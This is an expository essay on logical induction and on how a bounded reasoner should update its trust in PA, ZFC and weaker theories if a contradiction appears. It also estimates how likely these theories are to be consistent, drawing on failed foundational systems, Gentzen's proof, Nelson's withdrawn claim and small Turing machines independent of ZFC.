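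An easy repair is to add an instruction to set every price to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, the program never carries out this instruction, and its prices are the same as before. But PA can now prove that the limits exist, because the usual proof applies if PA is consistent, and the limits are all 0 if it is inconsistent.

Garrabrant points out that this repair violates condition 2. Take any tautology. Its price tends to 1, but PA proves only that its limiting price is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. If the inductor gives Con(PA) a limiting price of 0.99, its expectation of the tautology's limiting price tends to

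0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99.

The inductor becomes certain of the tautology but, because it doubts PA's consistency, still gives a 1 per cent probability to eventually rejecting it.

Garrabrant suggested starting with a deductive process that is consistent by construction. The process would add a sentence to its list only if the sentence did not contradict the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Since PA is consistent, the process would never leave out a theorem. PA could then prove that the prices form a logical inductor over some consistent set of sentences, though not that this set is PA. The tautology would no longer cause a problem, because its limiting price would be 1 whether or not PA was consistent.

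It does not follow that condition 2 holds for every sentence. One reader of the post described a version in which the process, on meeting a contradiction, adds the alphabetically first sentence compatible with the list so far. The reader argued that, for all but finitely many days n, PA proves that the price on day n is close to the limit, so provability induction would make the inductor certain of this. The reader later marked this step as false and suspected that the construction itself was broken.

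PA can prove that there is some day after which the price stays close to its limit, but it may not be able to prove this for any particular day. In a model of PA + not-Con(PA), the process reaches a contradiction on a nonstandard day, after every ordinary day has passed. The prices may then change again, so prices on ordinary days need not be close to the limit.

The same reader suggested that PA's consistency should make no difference to the prices the inductor expects on any day that a program can name. For a fixed sentence A, provability induction confirms this. The price of A converges, so from some point on, the prices on day n and day f(n) differ by less than 0.01. A finite calculation verifies each instance of this, so each is a theorem of PA, and the inductor learns to assign it a probability near 1 whether we condition on Con(PA) or on not-Con(PA). Even conditional on PA being inconsistent,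 the inductor expects the price of A on day f(n) to be close to the price on day n.

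## Spreading belief over several axiom systems, and what happens after a contradiction

The guarantees of a logical inductor over PA hold only if PA is consistent. If someone found a contradiction in PA or ZFC, mathematicians would fall back on a weaker theory. An agent that has put all its confidence in one theory cannot do that, because it has never considered what would be true if that theory were inconsistent.

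### What breaks when a trusted theory is inconsistent

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose an axiom system T proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. Since T proves A, it proves "A or B". Since it also proves not-A, it proves B. It proves not-B in the same way. If the contradiction takes a million symbols to derive, every short sentence has a proof only slightly longer than that.

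Conditioning does not help either. An agent that gave probability 1 to all the axioms now learns that at least one of them is false. Its new probability for a sentence A should be

P(A and some axiom is false) / P(some axiom is false) = 0 / 0,

which is undefined. Only an agent with limited computing power can get into this position, because it may not have found the contradiction yet.

*thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* works out rules that require an agent to be coherent only with respect to what it has found out so far. If the agent has found that not-A leads to a contradiction, it must give A probability 1, and if it has found that A and B exclude each other, their probabilities must add up to that of "A or B". But no assignment obeys these rules once the agent has derived a contradiction from A and another from not-A, as it eventually can if it reasons from inconsistent axioms.

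If the deductive process lists the theorems of an inconsistent theory T, a logical inductor still has prices after the contradiction appears, but its defining criterion no longer restricts them. A trader can exploit the market only if its net worth, measured in the worlds plausible on each day, has no upper bound.

1. No world makes all the theorems of T true. By the compactness theorem, some finite number of them already cannot all be true together.
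2. The list never shrinks, so from some day N onwards it contains all of these theorems, and no world is plausible any more. Days from N onwards therefore contribute nothing to the set of net worths.
3. Before day N, a trader makes finitely many trades, and each share is worth at most a dollar. Its net worth on those days has an upper bound.
4. So no trader exploits the market, whatever the prices are.

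Every computable sequence of prices is therefore a logical inductor over T, even one whose prices are all 0 or jump between 0 and 1 forever. The existence theorem in *Logical Induction* covers every deductive process, including contradictory ones, but for those it is trivially true.

Garrabrant's filter, which admits a sentence only if it does not contradict the earlier ones, would keep some worlds plausible. But after the contradiction, T proves every sentence and its negation, and the filter keeps whichever is proved first. If the true result of a long calculation is proved second, the filter excludes it permanently.

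A safer approach is to condition an inductor over pure logic on the axioms of ZFC, which treats the axioms as a supposition. If ZFC turns out to be inconsistent, the guarantees no longer hold for the conditional prices, but they still hold for the unconditional prices because pure logic is consistent. The agent can return to the unconditional prices and condition on PA instead. It must then decide how much the inconsistency of ZFC should count against PA.

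### A ladder of three theories

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) argues that a contradiction in PA would bring down all of mathematics only if mathematics had a single possible foundation. The available systems range from very weak ones to set theories with axioms stronger than ZFC's. Mathematicians would most likely analyse the contradiction and adopt a system that avoids it.

Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), the weak theory that Tait identified with finitist mathematics, is below PA on this scale, and PA is below ZFC. Each stronger theory can reproduce the proofs of the weaker ones, so if ZFC is consistent, PA is too, and if PA is consistent, so is PRA. If an agent gives probability 0.9999 to the consistency of PRA, 0.999 to that of PA and 0.99 to that of ZFC, subtraction gives the probabilities of the four possible cases. For example, the probability that only ZFC is inconsistent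 is 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009.

| Case | At first | After a contradiction in ZFC | After a contradiction in PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are consistent | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Only ZFC is inconsistent | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0 |
| ZFC and PA are inconsistent, PRA is consistent | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| All three are inconsistent | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A contradiction in ZFC rules out the first case. The other three had a total probability of 0.01, so we divide each of their probabilities by 0.01. Of these, PA is consistent only in the second, so the probability that it is consistent falls from 0.999 to 0.9. PRA is consistent in the second and third, so its probability of consistency falls from 0.9999 to 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. A later contradiction in PA would lower PRA's probability of consistency to 0.9.

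The doubt about PA after a contradiction in ZFC can be computed directly by dividing the earlier doubt about PA by the earlier doubt about ZFC, which gives 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. An agent that had no doubt about PA would remain certain of it after ZFC failed, but if PA then produced a contradiction, the agent's updated probabilities would be 0 / 0, which is undefined.

The doubts in this example must allow for an actual contradiction, with a proof of finite length. The 0.99 agent's doubt about Con(PA) concerned only "proofs" of nonstandard length, so conditioning on an actual contradiction would give it 0 / 0 as well. The agent on the ladder must therefore be a limited reasoner that does not yet know the results of all finite searches.

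### A contradiction that uses only some of the axioms

A proof of a contradiction shows which axioms it uses. Let F be ZFC without the axiom of replacement, which allows a new set to be built by replacing each member of an old set with something else. F is still strong enough to reproduce PA. Suppose the agent initially assigned a probability of 0.995 to F being consistent.

If the contradiction does not use replacement, then F is inconsistent as well. The new doubt about PA is 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2, so PA falls to 0.8, and PRA falls to 0.98. This is worse news for arithmetic than a contradiction in ZFC about which the agent knows nothing more. The weaker the inconsistent fragment, the greater the damage:

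| Inconsistent theory | Its initial probability of being consistent | PA afterwards | PRA afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| ZFC without replacement | 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| A weaker fragment that still reproduces PA | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| PA itself | 0.999 | 0 | 0.9 |

The shortcut works only for fragments that can reproduce PA. The consistency of any other fragment would not guarantee PA's, so the agent would need a separate estimate of how likely it is that both are inconsistent.

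If the contradiction uses replacement, F may still be inconsistent, because someone may later find a contradiction that doesn't. When the agent first hears that ZFC is inconsistent, it gives F a probability of 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. PA would return to 1 if the agent then became certain that F was consistent, and would fall to 0.8 if it learned that F was inconsistent. The average of these two values is 0.9, which is the value PA had before the agent knew the details.

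The same method can show which axiom is most likely to be false. Suppose a contradiction uses ten axioms, and the agent's doubts about them are independent, at 0.0001 for each of nine and 0.01 for the tenth. The probability that at least one is false is about 0.0109. After the contradiction, the doubt about the tenth axiom is 0.01 / 0.0109, or about 92 per cent, and the doubt about each of the others is about 0.9 per cent. The new doubts add up to slightly more than 1 because at least one axiom must be false and more than one may be.

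### Theories as hidden structure behind observations

The ladder takes its initial probabilities as given. Paul Christiano's report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) suggests how experience could inform them. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report*, Christiano proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates them on observations. Since no program can compute a coherent assignment that is certain of PA, he relaxes the requirement of logical consistency to suit reasoners with limited computing power. The difficulty is doing this without losing useful logical inferences or the ability to update correctly on evidence.

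Christiano treats mathematical theories as latent structure, which we can infer from observations as doctors infer a disease from symptoms. A theory of arithmetic constrains what calculators display and what people get when they count, so these observations are evidence about the theory.

Reports of contradictions would then be physical observations too, and they could be mistaken. Suppose an agent gives PA a 0.001 probability of being inconsistent, and a computer reports that it has checked a proof of 0 = 1. Let the probability of such a report be one in a thousand if PA is inconsistent, and one in a million if PA is consistent and the report comes from a fault in the machine. The two explanations then have almost the same weight:

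0.001 · 0.001 = 0.000001, against 0.999 · 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001.

The agent should assign about a 50 per cent chance that PA is inconsistent. If a second, independent machine with the same fault rate confirms the proof, the chance rises to about 99.9999 per cent. An agent that began with probability 1 for PA's consistency would attribute the proof to machine faults, no matter how many machines agreed.

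Observations can favour one theory over another only if the two make different predictions. If PA is sound, PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA) agree about every finite calculation, so no computer output can distinguish them. PA and ZFC also agree about finite calculations if both are consistent. A century of correct results is therefore much stronger evidence for the arithmetic that ZFC proves than for its claims about infinite sets.

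In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane criticise a related view, which Russell outlined and Gödel championed. On that view, we accept axioms because they best systematise our mathematical intuitions, just as laws of nature systematise observations. They object that mathematics has nothing comparable to scientists' agreement on the data to be systematised. This is a serious difficulty for set theory, where people's intuitions about infinite sets conflict. It is less of a problem for Christiano's approach to arithmetic, because people agree about what a calculator displayed.

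*Logical Induction* raises another difficulty by grouping Christiano's report with Hacking's proposal, which leaves open what probabilities an agent should have before it has proved an implication. In the ladder, the agent knew from the start that Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA). But if nobody has worked out how two theories are related, such a rule would not determine how much a contradiction in one should lower the probability that the other is consistent.

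### Weighing proofs by their length

Another approach does not abandon inconsistent axioms at all. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from an earlier suggestion by another member. In an inconsistent theory, every sentence has both proofs and refutations, so one can let the two sides compete, as in a courtroom, and give shorter arguments more weight. We encode proofs as strings of bits and generate bits at random. The probability of a sentence A is then

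P(A) = (chance of a proof of A) / (chance of a proof of A or of not-A).

A particular 20-bit proof has probability 2⁻²⁰ of coming up. If A has one 20-bit proof and one 30-bit refutation, and we ignore all longer ones, then A gets probability 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

The post generalises this to an interval from Pmin(A) to Pmax(A). Each piece of evidence has an *energy*, a penalty that depends on the probability q that one gives to A. For a proof of A the penalty is (1 − q)², and for a refutation it is q². We multiply each penalty by 2 to the power of minus the length of the evidence in bits, and add them up. The interval consists of all the values of q at which the total is smallest. If the proofs have total weight a and the refutations have total weight b, the total is

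a(1 − q)² + bq²,

which is smallest at q = a / (a + b), the courtroom ratio. If there is no evidence at all, the total is 0 for every q, and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

Evidence for A can also be indirect, such as a proof that Pmin(A) is at least 0.9. This proof penalises only values of q below 0.9, so if it is the only evidence, the interval runs from 0.9 to 1. The author hopes to get around Löb's theorem this way. An agent that learns that its successor has strong evidence for A can raise its own probability for A without first proving that whatever is provable is true. One reader objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim is not always strong evidence for the claim. The author replied that the strengths multiply, so more indirect evidence counts for less.

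A contradiction does little damage in this system to the part of the theory with short proofs, though it makes the part with only long proofs unusable. Suppose the shortest contradiction in a set of axioms takes 1,000 bits. Because everything follows from a contradiction, every short sentence has a refutation of slightly more than 1,000 bits. A 900-bit proof of a theorem outweighs that refutation by roughly 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, so the theorem's probability hardly changes. If a theorem's shortest direct proof takes 1,200 bits, the proofs that go through the contradiction far outweigh it. Those proofs support the theorem and its negation about equally, so the theorem's probability depends mainly on details of the encoding.

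The drawback is that a proof's length does not show whether it uses the faulty axiom. A 900-bit proof that relies on that axiom keeps as much weight as one that does not, whereas an agent on the ladder would reject the first and keep the second. But the post also has a different purpose. An agent comparing its options must consider what would happen if it took an action that it will in fact reject. If its axioms imply that it will not take the action, adding the assumption that it does makes them inconsistent.

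To take account of new evidence, one minimises the energy again, because the system has no rule of conditioning. Limiting the evidence to D bits makes the probability intervals computable, but the time required grows exponentially with D. In a consistent theory, provable sentences get probability 1 and refutable ones get 0. The author expected a version of the addition rule for intervals to follow, but had not checked it. The author also believed, but had not proved, that the minimum energy is 0 in every consistent theory and that Pmin and Pmax coincide in many interesting cases. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so the interval for Con(PA) depends entirely on indirect evidence, and the unproved cases are the important ones here.

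### Mathematics as a random process of claims

*A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science* (Wolpert and Kinney, 2022) starts with what mathematicians do instead of with axioms. It defines a *claim* as a question paired with an answer, for example "Does P equal NP?" with "no". This open question is whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A *stochastic mathematical system* is a random process that produces a finite list of claims at each step. It can represent one mathematician or the whole community. The questions and answers need not belong to any formal language, and the list need not include everything that follows logically from its claims.

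Suppose the process has produced a set of claims C. Its beliefs about the answer v to a question q are

P(v given q and C) = P(the list contains C and the claim (q, v)) / P(the list contains C and some answer to q).

For "What is 2 + 2?" all the probability may be on one answer, while for whether P = NP it will be spread over two. Updating means adding a claim to C and recalculating the ratio.

Wolpert and Kinney distinguish between *explicit* and *hidden* contradictions. A contradiction is explicit if the same list contains two answers to the same question, and hidden if claims about different questions conflict. A hidden contradiction does not by itself affect the process. If mathematicians accept ten axioms that together imply 0 = 1, the process need not assert that 0 = 1, because nothing forces it to derive the consequences. Wolpert and Kinney also allow that mathematics itself might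 contain contradictions, or that some questions might have only a probability distribution over answers.

For their main results, they assume that the community's process is *backward-consistent*, meaning that after some step it never withdraws a claim. The probability that its list contains any given set of claims then converges to a limit. They defend this assumption by noting that non-Euclidean geometry did not overturn any answer to a well-posed question about what follows from Euclid's parallel postulate. A contradiction in ZFC would likewise leave intact the claim that ZFC proves a particular theorem, though not the claim that the theorem is true.

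A community might answer "yes" to the question "Is ZFC consistent?" and later find a contradiction in ZFC. If the community is backward-consistent, it cannot withdraw "yes", and adding "no" would make it contradict itself explicitly. To avoid that, it would have to ignore the discovery. It could record the discovery only if it had left the question open. The formula for beliefs also divides by a probability, so an agent that learns a set of claims to which its process gave probability 0 gets 0/0, as does the agent that was certain of its axioms.

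Wolpert and Kinney propose calibration with the far-future community of all mathematicians as a standard for good reasoning. A mathematician is calibrated if, on average, the probabilities she predicts for that community's answers are close to those it will eventually settle on. If the community will disagree forever, she should predict a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Wolpert and Kinney derive conditions under which, for calibrated reasoners, several lines of evidence make a claim more probable, and conditions under which a claim gains support by explaining something already accepted.

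These results support someone who trusts PA for several different reasons, but only under a condition that is hard to check, since nobody can consult the far-future community. The framework also has no rule that makes the failure of ZFC count against PA. A modeller can choose the joint probabilities of the process so that, after ZFC fails, confidence in PA falls to 0.9, falls to 0.1 or stays the same.

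### Where the probabilities of the theories come from

The ladder gives PA a definite probability after a contradiction in ZFC, but that probability is very sensitive to the initial numbers. Suppose three people all give ZFC a 0.99 chance of being consistent, and give PA chances of 0.9999, 0.999 and 0.9901. All three are at least 99 per cent sure of PA, and the differences between them are too small to affect anyone's work in arithmetic. After a contradiction in ZFC, their probabilities for PA are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.01, so the first person would keep PA and the third would abandon it.

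Weighting theories by simplicity would not settle whether a contradiction in ZFC would extend to PA. PRA, PA and ZFC all have fairly short descriptions, and the differences in length are not evidence either way.

Hutter and colleagues ask how the given probabilities of some sentences should determine those of others. They start from a prior that rules out as little as possible and apply the principle of minimum relative entropy, which selects the assignment that meets the given probabilities while departing least from the prior. Suppose we require only that Con(ZFC) have probability 0.99. (We have to drop the Gaifman condition, which would force that probability to 0 or 1.) The principle then rescales the prior separately for the cases where ZFC is consistent and where it is not. The probability of Con(PA) given not-Con(ZFC) stays as it was in the prior, so the principle doesn't help us choose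 it.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), anyone who combines logic with probability must choose between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one. An agent with an inconsistent distribution can move steadily closer to consistency by updating on what it proves. But *Embedded Agency* expresses doubt that a prior over mathematics, updated on proofs, captures how mathematicians form conjectures, unless one restricts the domain and designs a sensible prior. The ladder covers only three theories and has a hand-designed prior, which makes it useful for examining one's own opinions. For example, one can ask how much one would still trust PA if ZFC turned out to be inconsistent. Someone who answers 0.9 and assigns probability 0.01 to ZFC being inconsistent must assign 0.001 to PA being inconsistent.

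### Which logic does the updating

An agent that doubts all the theories on its list must still use some reasoning to compare them. For the ladder, it only needs to check whether a finite string is a proof of a contradiction, divide fractions, and know that a contradiction in PA yields one in ZFC, which it can establish by translating the proof line by line. None of this requires infinite sets or the full induction principle of PA, so the agent can keep updating after ZFC and PA have failed.

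This becomes harder with PRA, the weakest theory on the list. The agent assigns a probability of 0.0001 to PRA being inconsistent, but one would normally prove general facts about translating proofs in PRA. The agent could add weaker theories to the list and rely on those. But it would still treat whatever it uses to calculate the probabilities as certain during the calculation, and no probability on the list accounts for an error there.

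One could also change the logic. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* mentions *paraconsistent* logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything and one can recover from it gracefully. Such a logic has to block the argument from A and not-A to an arbitrary B, and many do so by rejecting its last step, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". An agent using such a logic could keep working with inconsistent axioms while it looked for the faulty one.

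However, the ladder depends on the step that these logics reject. When ZFC failed, the agent ruled out the first of four cases and concluded that one of the other three must hold. If a case and its negation could both be true, refuting the case would not justify moving its probability to the others. The agent could use a paraconsistent logic inside the theory it suspects and classical logic to compare theories, but it would then be relying on classical logic without assigning any probability to that logic being wrong.

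## How probable it is that PA and ZFC are consistent

An agent on the ladder of three theories must start with some doubt about each one. The earlier figures of 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for ZFC were only examples, and small changes to them had large effects once a contradiction turned up. Better figures would have to come from evidence about the theories.

The track record of comparable systems could justify a probability that PA or ZFC is consistent. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) uses a test that he credits to Yudkowsky: someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of an answer should expect to get about one in 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong. Foundational theories offer too few cases for this test, since logicians have proposed perhaps a few dozen serious candidates. Even if thirty comparable systems had all proved free of contradiction, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates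 the chance of a failure as (failures + 1) / (cases + 2), would give the next system a 1 in 32 chance of being inconsistent. Much greater confidence requires an argument as well as a count. The actual record also includes several systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

### Systems that turned out to be inconsistent

| System | Proposed | Contradiction found | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1902, by Russell | 9 |
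| Alonzo Church's foundation for logic | 1932 | 1935, by Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser | 3 |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, first edition | 1940 | 1942, by Rosser | 2 |
| Reinhardt cardinals, added to ZFC | 1967 | 1970, by Kenneth Kunen | 3 |
| Per Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | within about a year, by Jean-Yves Girard | 1 |

Frege wrote in 1893 that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over the principle about sets that Russell later used to derive a contradiction. Church knew about Russell's paradox and tried to avoid it by restricting the law that every statement is either true or false, but his system let functions apply to themselves. His students Kleene and Rosser found the contradiction. Quine's system distinguished sets from larger collections called classes, but it counted too many classes as sets. Martin-Löf's theory had a type of all types.

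William Reinhardt proposed an extra axiom for set theory, which postulates a map from the universe of all sets into itself that preserves every truth but moves some sets. Kunen refuted this axiom, but his proof uses the axiom of choice, so it leaves open whether such a map could exist without choice.

These systems lasted 3.6 years on average. ZFC took roughly its present form in 1922, and PA dates from the 1880s. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent and people found contradictions at a constant rate, with an average wait of 3.6 years. The chance that ZFC would have survived until 2026 would then be less than one in a trillion.

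The table does not support so strong a conclusion, because it contains only contradictions that were easy enough for somebody to find. A system whose shortest contradiction fills a billion pages would be missing from the table, and we would count it as a success. One such system is PA plus the false axiom that some very long-running program never halts. No program can take any list of axioms and compute a length by which a contradiction must appear if there is one, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

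The table may also make PA and ZFC look riskier than they are. The systems of Frege, Church and Martin-Löf all allowed some form of unrestricted self-application, and Ernst Zermelo designed his 1908 axioms, the core of ZFC, to block it. PA does not deal with collections. Most of the failed systems also had successors that dropped or weakened the faulty principle and kept nearly everything else. For example, Church's theory of functions, without the logic he built around it, became the lambda calculus, which many programming languages draw on.

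### Gentzen's proof and the standard model

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem meant he had to assume something that PA does not prove, and the only such assumption he used was a principle about counting down.

The countdowns run through *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω. The ordinals continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω · 2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal after all such towers of powers of ω is ε₀. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, and a program can compute which of two notations stands for the smaller ordinal.

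A countdown from ω must first drop to some ordinary number, say a million, and can then take at most a million more steps. A countdown from ω · 2 may drop to ω plus a million, take a million steps to reach ω, and then choose another number to drop to. It takes longer, but it also ends. Gentzen's proof goes as follows:

1. Assign to each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀.
2. Show how to turn any proof of 0 = 1 into another proof of 0 = 1 with a smaller ordinal.
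3. A single proof of 0 = 1 would therefore start a countdown that never ends.
4. Every countdown from below ε₀ ends, so there is no proof of 0 = 1.

Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), the weakest theory on the ladder, is enough for the first three steps. For each particular tower, PA proves the principle in step 4 for countdowns from below that tower, but it does not prove the principle for all towers at once. Similarly, for each n, PA proves its own n-consistency, but it does not prove Con(PA).

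*The Unprovability of Consistency* asks why a proof of Con(ZFC) in a stronger theory would hardly reassure someone who doubts ZFC. Such a person has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory. This objection applies only partly to Gentzen's proof of Con(PA), because PRA with the countdown principle is not an extension of PA. It lacks induction for formulas with many quantifiers, the part of PA that sceptics distrust most. Since this theory proves Con(PA), a sceptic who has no doubts about PRA and gives the countdown principle probability 0.99 must give Con(PA) a probability of at least 0.99.

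One can picture the countdowns for the first few towers, but the usual general argument for the principle applies induction to more and more complicated formulas, and so relies on what the sceptic doubts. Tarski reportedly joked that Gentzen's proof had raised his confidence in PA by an epsilon. Martin-Löf's first type theory is a reason for caution. He had argued that every calculation in it ends, which would have made it consistent, but his argument relied on the same assumption about types that Girard showed to be contradictory.

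Most mathematicians would give a simpler reason for believing Con(PA): the axioms are true of the natural numbers, and true statements cannot contradict one another. This argument can be made into a formal proof in ZFC, which proves that the set of natural numbers exists. The argument is only as good as one's confidence that "the natural numbers" refers to a definite structure, in which induction holds even for formulas that quantify over all numbers several times. Frege also thought that his axioms described something real, and they were inconsistent, but people understand 0, 1, 2, … much better than they understood Frege's sets, and they agree about the results of calculations.

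For ZFC, the corresponding picture is a universe in which sets appear in stages, each set made up of sets from earlier stages. The stages continue far beyond what a person could survey, and no proof comparable to Gentzen's is known for ZFC. This is a good reason to give Con(ZFC) a lower probability than Con(PA).

### Nelson and Voevodsky

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, thought that our conception of the natural numbers was circular, because we explain what a number is by saying that induction holds for numbers, and then apply induction to formulas that already refer to all numbers. In September 2011 he announced that he could derive a contradiction in PA, and even in a much weaker theory.

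His argument adapted a proof of Gödel's second theorem that Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had published in 2010. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains how that proof works. The *complexity* of a number is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for each consistent theory T with enough arithmetic, there is a limit L such that T cannot prove that any particular number has complexity greater than L. Otherwise a short program could search the proofs of T for such a number and print it, so the number would have low complexity after all.

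Let N be one more than the number of programs of length up to L. There are too few of these programs to print every number from 1 to N, so at least one of the numbers has complexity above L. If there were exactly one, we could run all the programs until they had printed every other number, which would prove that the remaining one has complexity above L. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof, so there must be at least two. The same reasoning shows that there are at least three, then four, and so on up to all N. But a very short program prints the number 1, so they cannot all have complexity above L.

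The argument fails because Chaitin's theorem holds only if T is consistent, so the reasoning works inside T only if T proves its own consistency. Nelson hoped to avoid this by limiting how complicated the proofs could be, since even weak theories can verify that sufficiently restricted proofs lead to no contradiction. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found that the argument did not stay within those limits. Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim within days, though he kept looking for a contradiction until his death in 2014.

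A capable mathematician spent decades looking for a contradiction where he thought one was most likely, and his failure to find one is slight evidence that PA is consistent. The withdrawal by itself is hardly evidence, because a faulty proof of a contradiction doesn't show whether PA is consistent.

In a 2010 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said that if we feel we know arithmetic is consistent, even though arithmetic cannot prove it, we may have knowledge that goes beyond proof, or the feeling may be an illusion. He wanted mathematicians to take seriously the possibility that it is an illusion, and Gentzen's countdown principle did not convince him otherwise. He did not expect mathematics to collapse if a contradiction appeared. He proposed looking for ways to identify reliable proofs inside a system that might be inconsistent, and hoped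 type theory would provide them.

Voevodsky presented no contradiction and gave no new reason to expect one. In his lecture, he mainly challenged the argument from the standard model by asking how much weight a strong feeling of knowing should carry. The challenge is serious for someone whose confidence in PA comes entirely from that feeling. It has less force against the evidence from failed searches for a contradiction, because that evidence doesn't depend on the feeling.

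### Probabilities that people have stated

Mathematicians rarely assign a probability to the consistency of PA or ZFC. Around 2010 the set theorist Hugh Woodin predicted that nobody would ever find a contradiction in certain theories much stronger than ZFC, but he did not say how likely he thought this was. People give probabilities more readily for open conjectures. Wolpert and Kinney remark that many computer scientists refuse to say whether P equals NP, but that almost all of them will happily give a probability.

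Aaronson gave several probabilities for mathematical claims in the comments on *Incompleteness ex machina*, around New Year 2019. He was about 98 per cent sure that P does not equal NP, and 99.99999 per cent sure that e + π is irrational. Joshua Zelinsky, a mathematician whose own figure for the second claim was about 99 per cent, asked him why he was so confident. Aaronson imagined the 10,000 questions and lowered his figure to 99.99 per cent. His doubt had grown a thousandfold in a short exchange, without any new mathematics. Stated doubts of less than one in a thousand probably reflect the speaker's habits with large numbers more than the mathematics, and I expect numbers for Con(PA) to be no firmer.

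### Updating on a century without a contradiction

The absence of a contradiction so far is evidence that a limited reasoner can use. (The coherent agent that was certain of PA learned nothing from it, because it had predicted the result of every finite search.) Suppose that someone starts with a 1 per cent probability that ZFC is inconsistent, and thinks that if it were, there would be a 30 per cent chance of somebody having found a contradiction by now. There are two ways in which nobody would have found one:

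- ZFC is inconsistent and the contradiction has escaped notice: 0.01 · 0.7 = 0.007.
- ZFC is consistent: 0.99.

The probability of inconsistency given that nobody has found a contradiction is therefore

0.007 / (0.007 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0070,

or about 0.7 per cent. A century of mathematics has removed only three tenths of the doubt. The same is roughly true of any small prior, so someone who starts at one in a million ends at about 0.7 in a million. The result depends mostly on the prior, for which the history of failed systems gives only weak guidance.

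The 30 per cent is an average over contradictions of very different lengths. The next table breaks it down by length, measured in pages of proof written with the usual abbreviations. The chances in the second and third columns are assumptions, chosen to average 30 per cent.

| Shortest contradiction in ZFC | Chance of this length, if ZFC is inconsistent | Chance of discovery by now | Probability before the update | Probability after |
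|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 pages | 20% | 95% | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| 100 to a million pages | 25% | 40% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| Longer, but a computer could store it | 25% | 4% | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| Too long for any computer to store | 30% | 0% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Any length | 100% | 30% | 1.00% | 0.70% |

The update makes a short contradiction very improbable but does not change the probability of the longest ones. If later generations ruled out every contradiction in the first three rows, the doubt would still be 0.3 per cent. Two people who started with the same doubt of 1 per cent and saw the same history could now have very different doubts. One who was sure from the start that any contradiction would take up at most 100 pages would now have a doubt of 0.05 per cent, while one who was sure that it would be too long to store would still have a doubt of 1 per cent.

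The second row is now within reach. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis of roughly 17 million lines of computer code. The organisation that develops Lean, the language he wrote it in, reported the next day that its checker had accepted the proof. At fifty lines a page, the proof would fill 340,000 pages. As people and programs produce more proofs of this size, they become more likely to find a contradiction of similar length if one exists, so the fact that none has been found becomes better evidence of consistency.

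The last row hardly matters in practice. The probability that anyone will ever exhibit a contradiction in ZFC is at most the sum of the first three rows, or 0.4 per cent. Anyone asking for the probability that ZFC is inconsistent should therefore say whether to count contradictions that nobody could write down.

People have done arithmetic for millennia, but this strengthens the case for PA over ZFC less than one might expect, because most of that arithmetic uses very little of PA. The logician Harvey Friedman has conjectured that nearly all published theorems about finite objects follow from a far weaker theory with very limited induction. If he is right, ordinary number theory seldom tests induction for formulas with many quantifiers, where Nelson expected trouble. On the other hand, any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZFC and in all the stronger theories that set theorists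 study, so their work tests PA too. They deliberately study axioms strong enough to risk inconsistency, and when Reinhardt proposed one that contradicts ZFC, Kunen proved the inconsistency within a few years.

### Machines that halt only if ZFC is inconsistent

A machine can also search for a contradiction by trying every proof. A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of 0s and 1s and follows a fixed table of instructions, with one pair of instructions for each of the machine's *states*. Some Turing machines go through all proofs from the axioms of set theory and stop only if they find a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, such a machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because that would amount to proving Con(ZFC).

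How small can the machine be? The first explicit answer, in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), was at most 340,943 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
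| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

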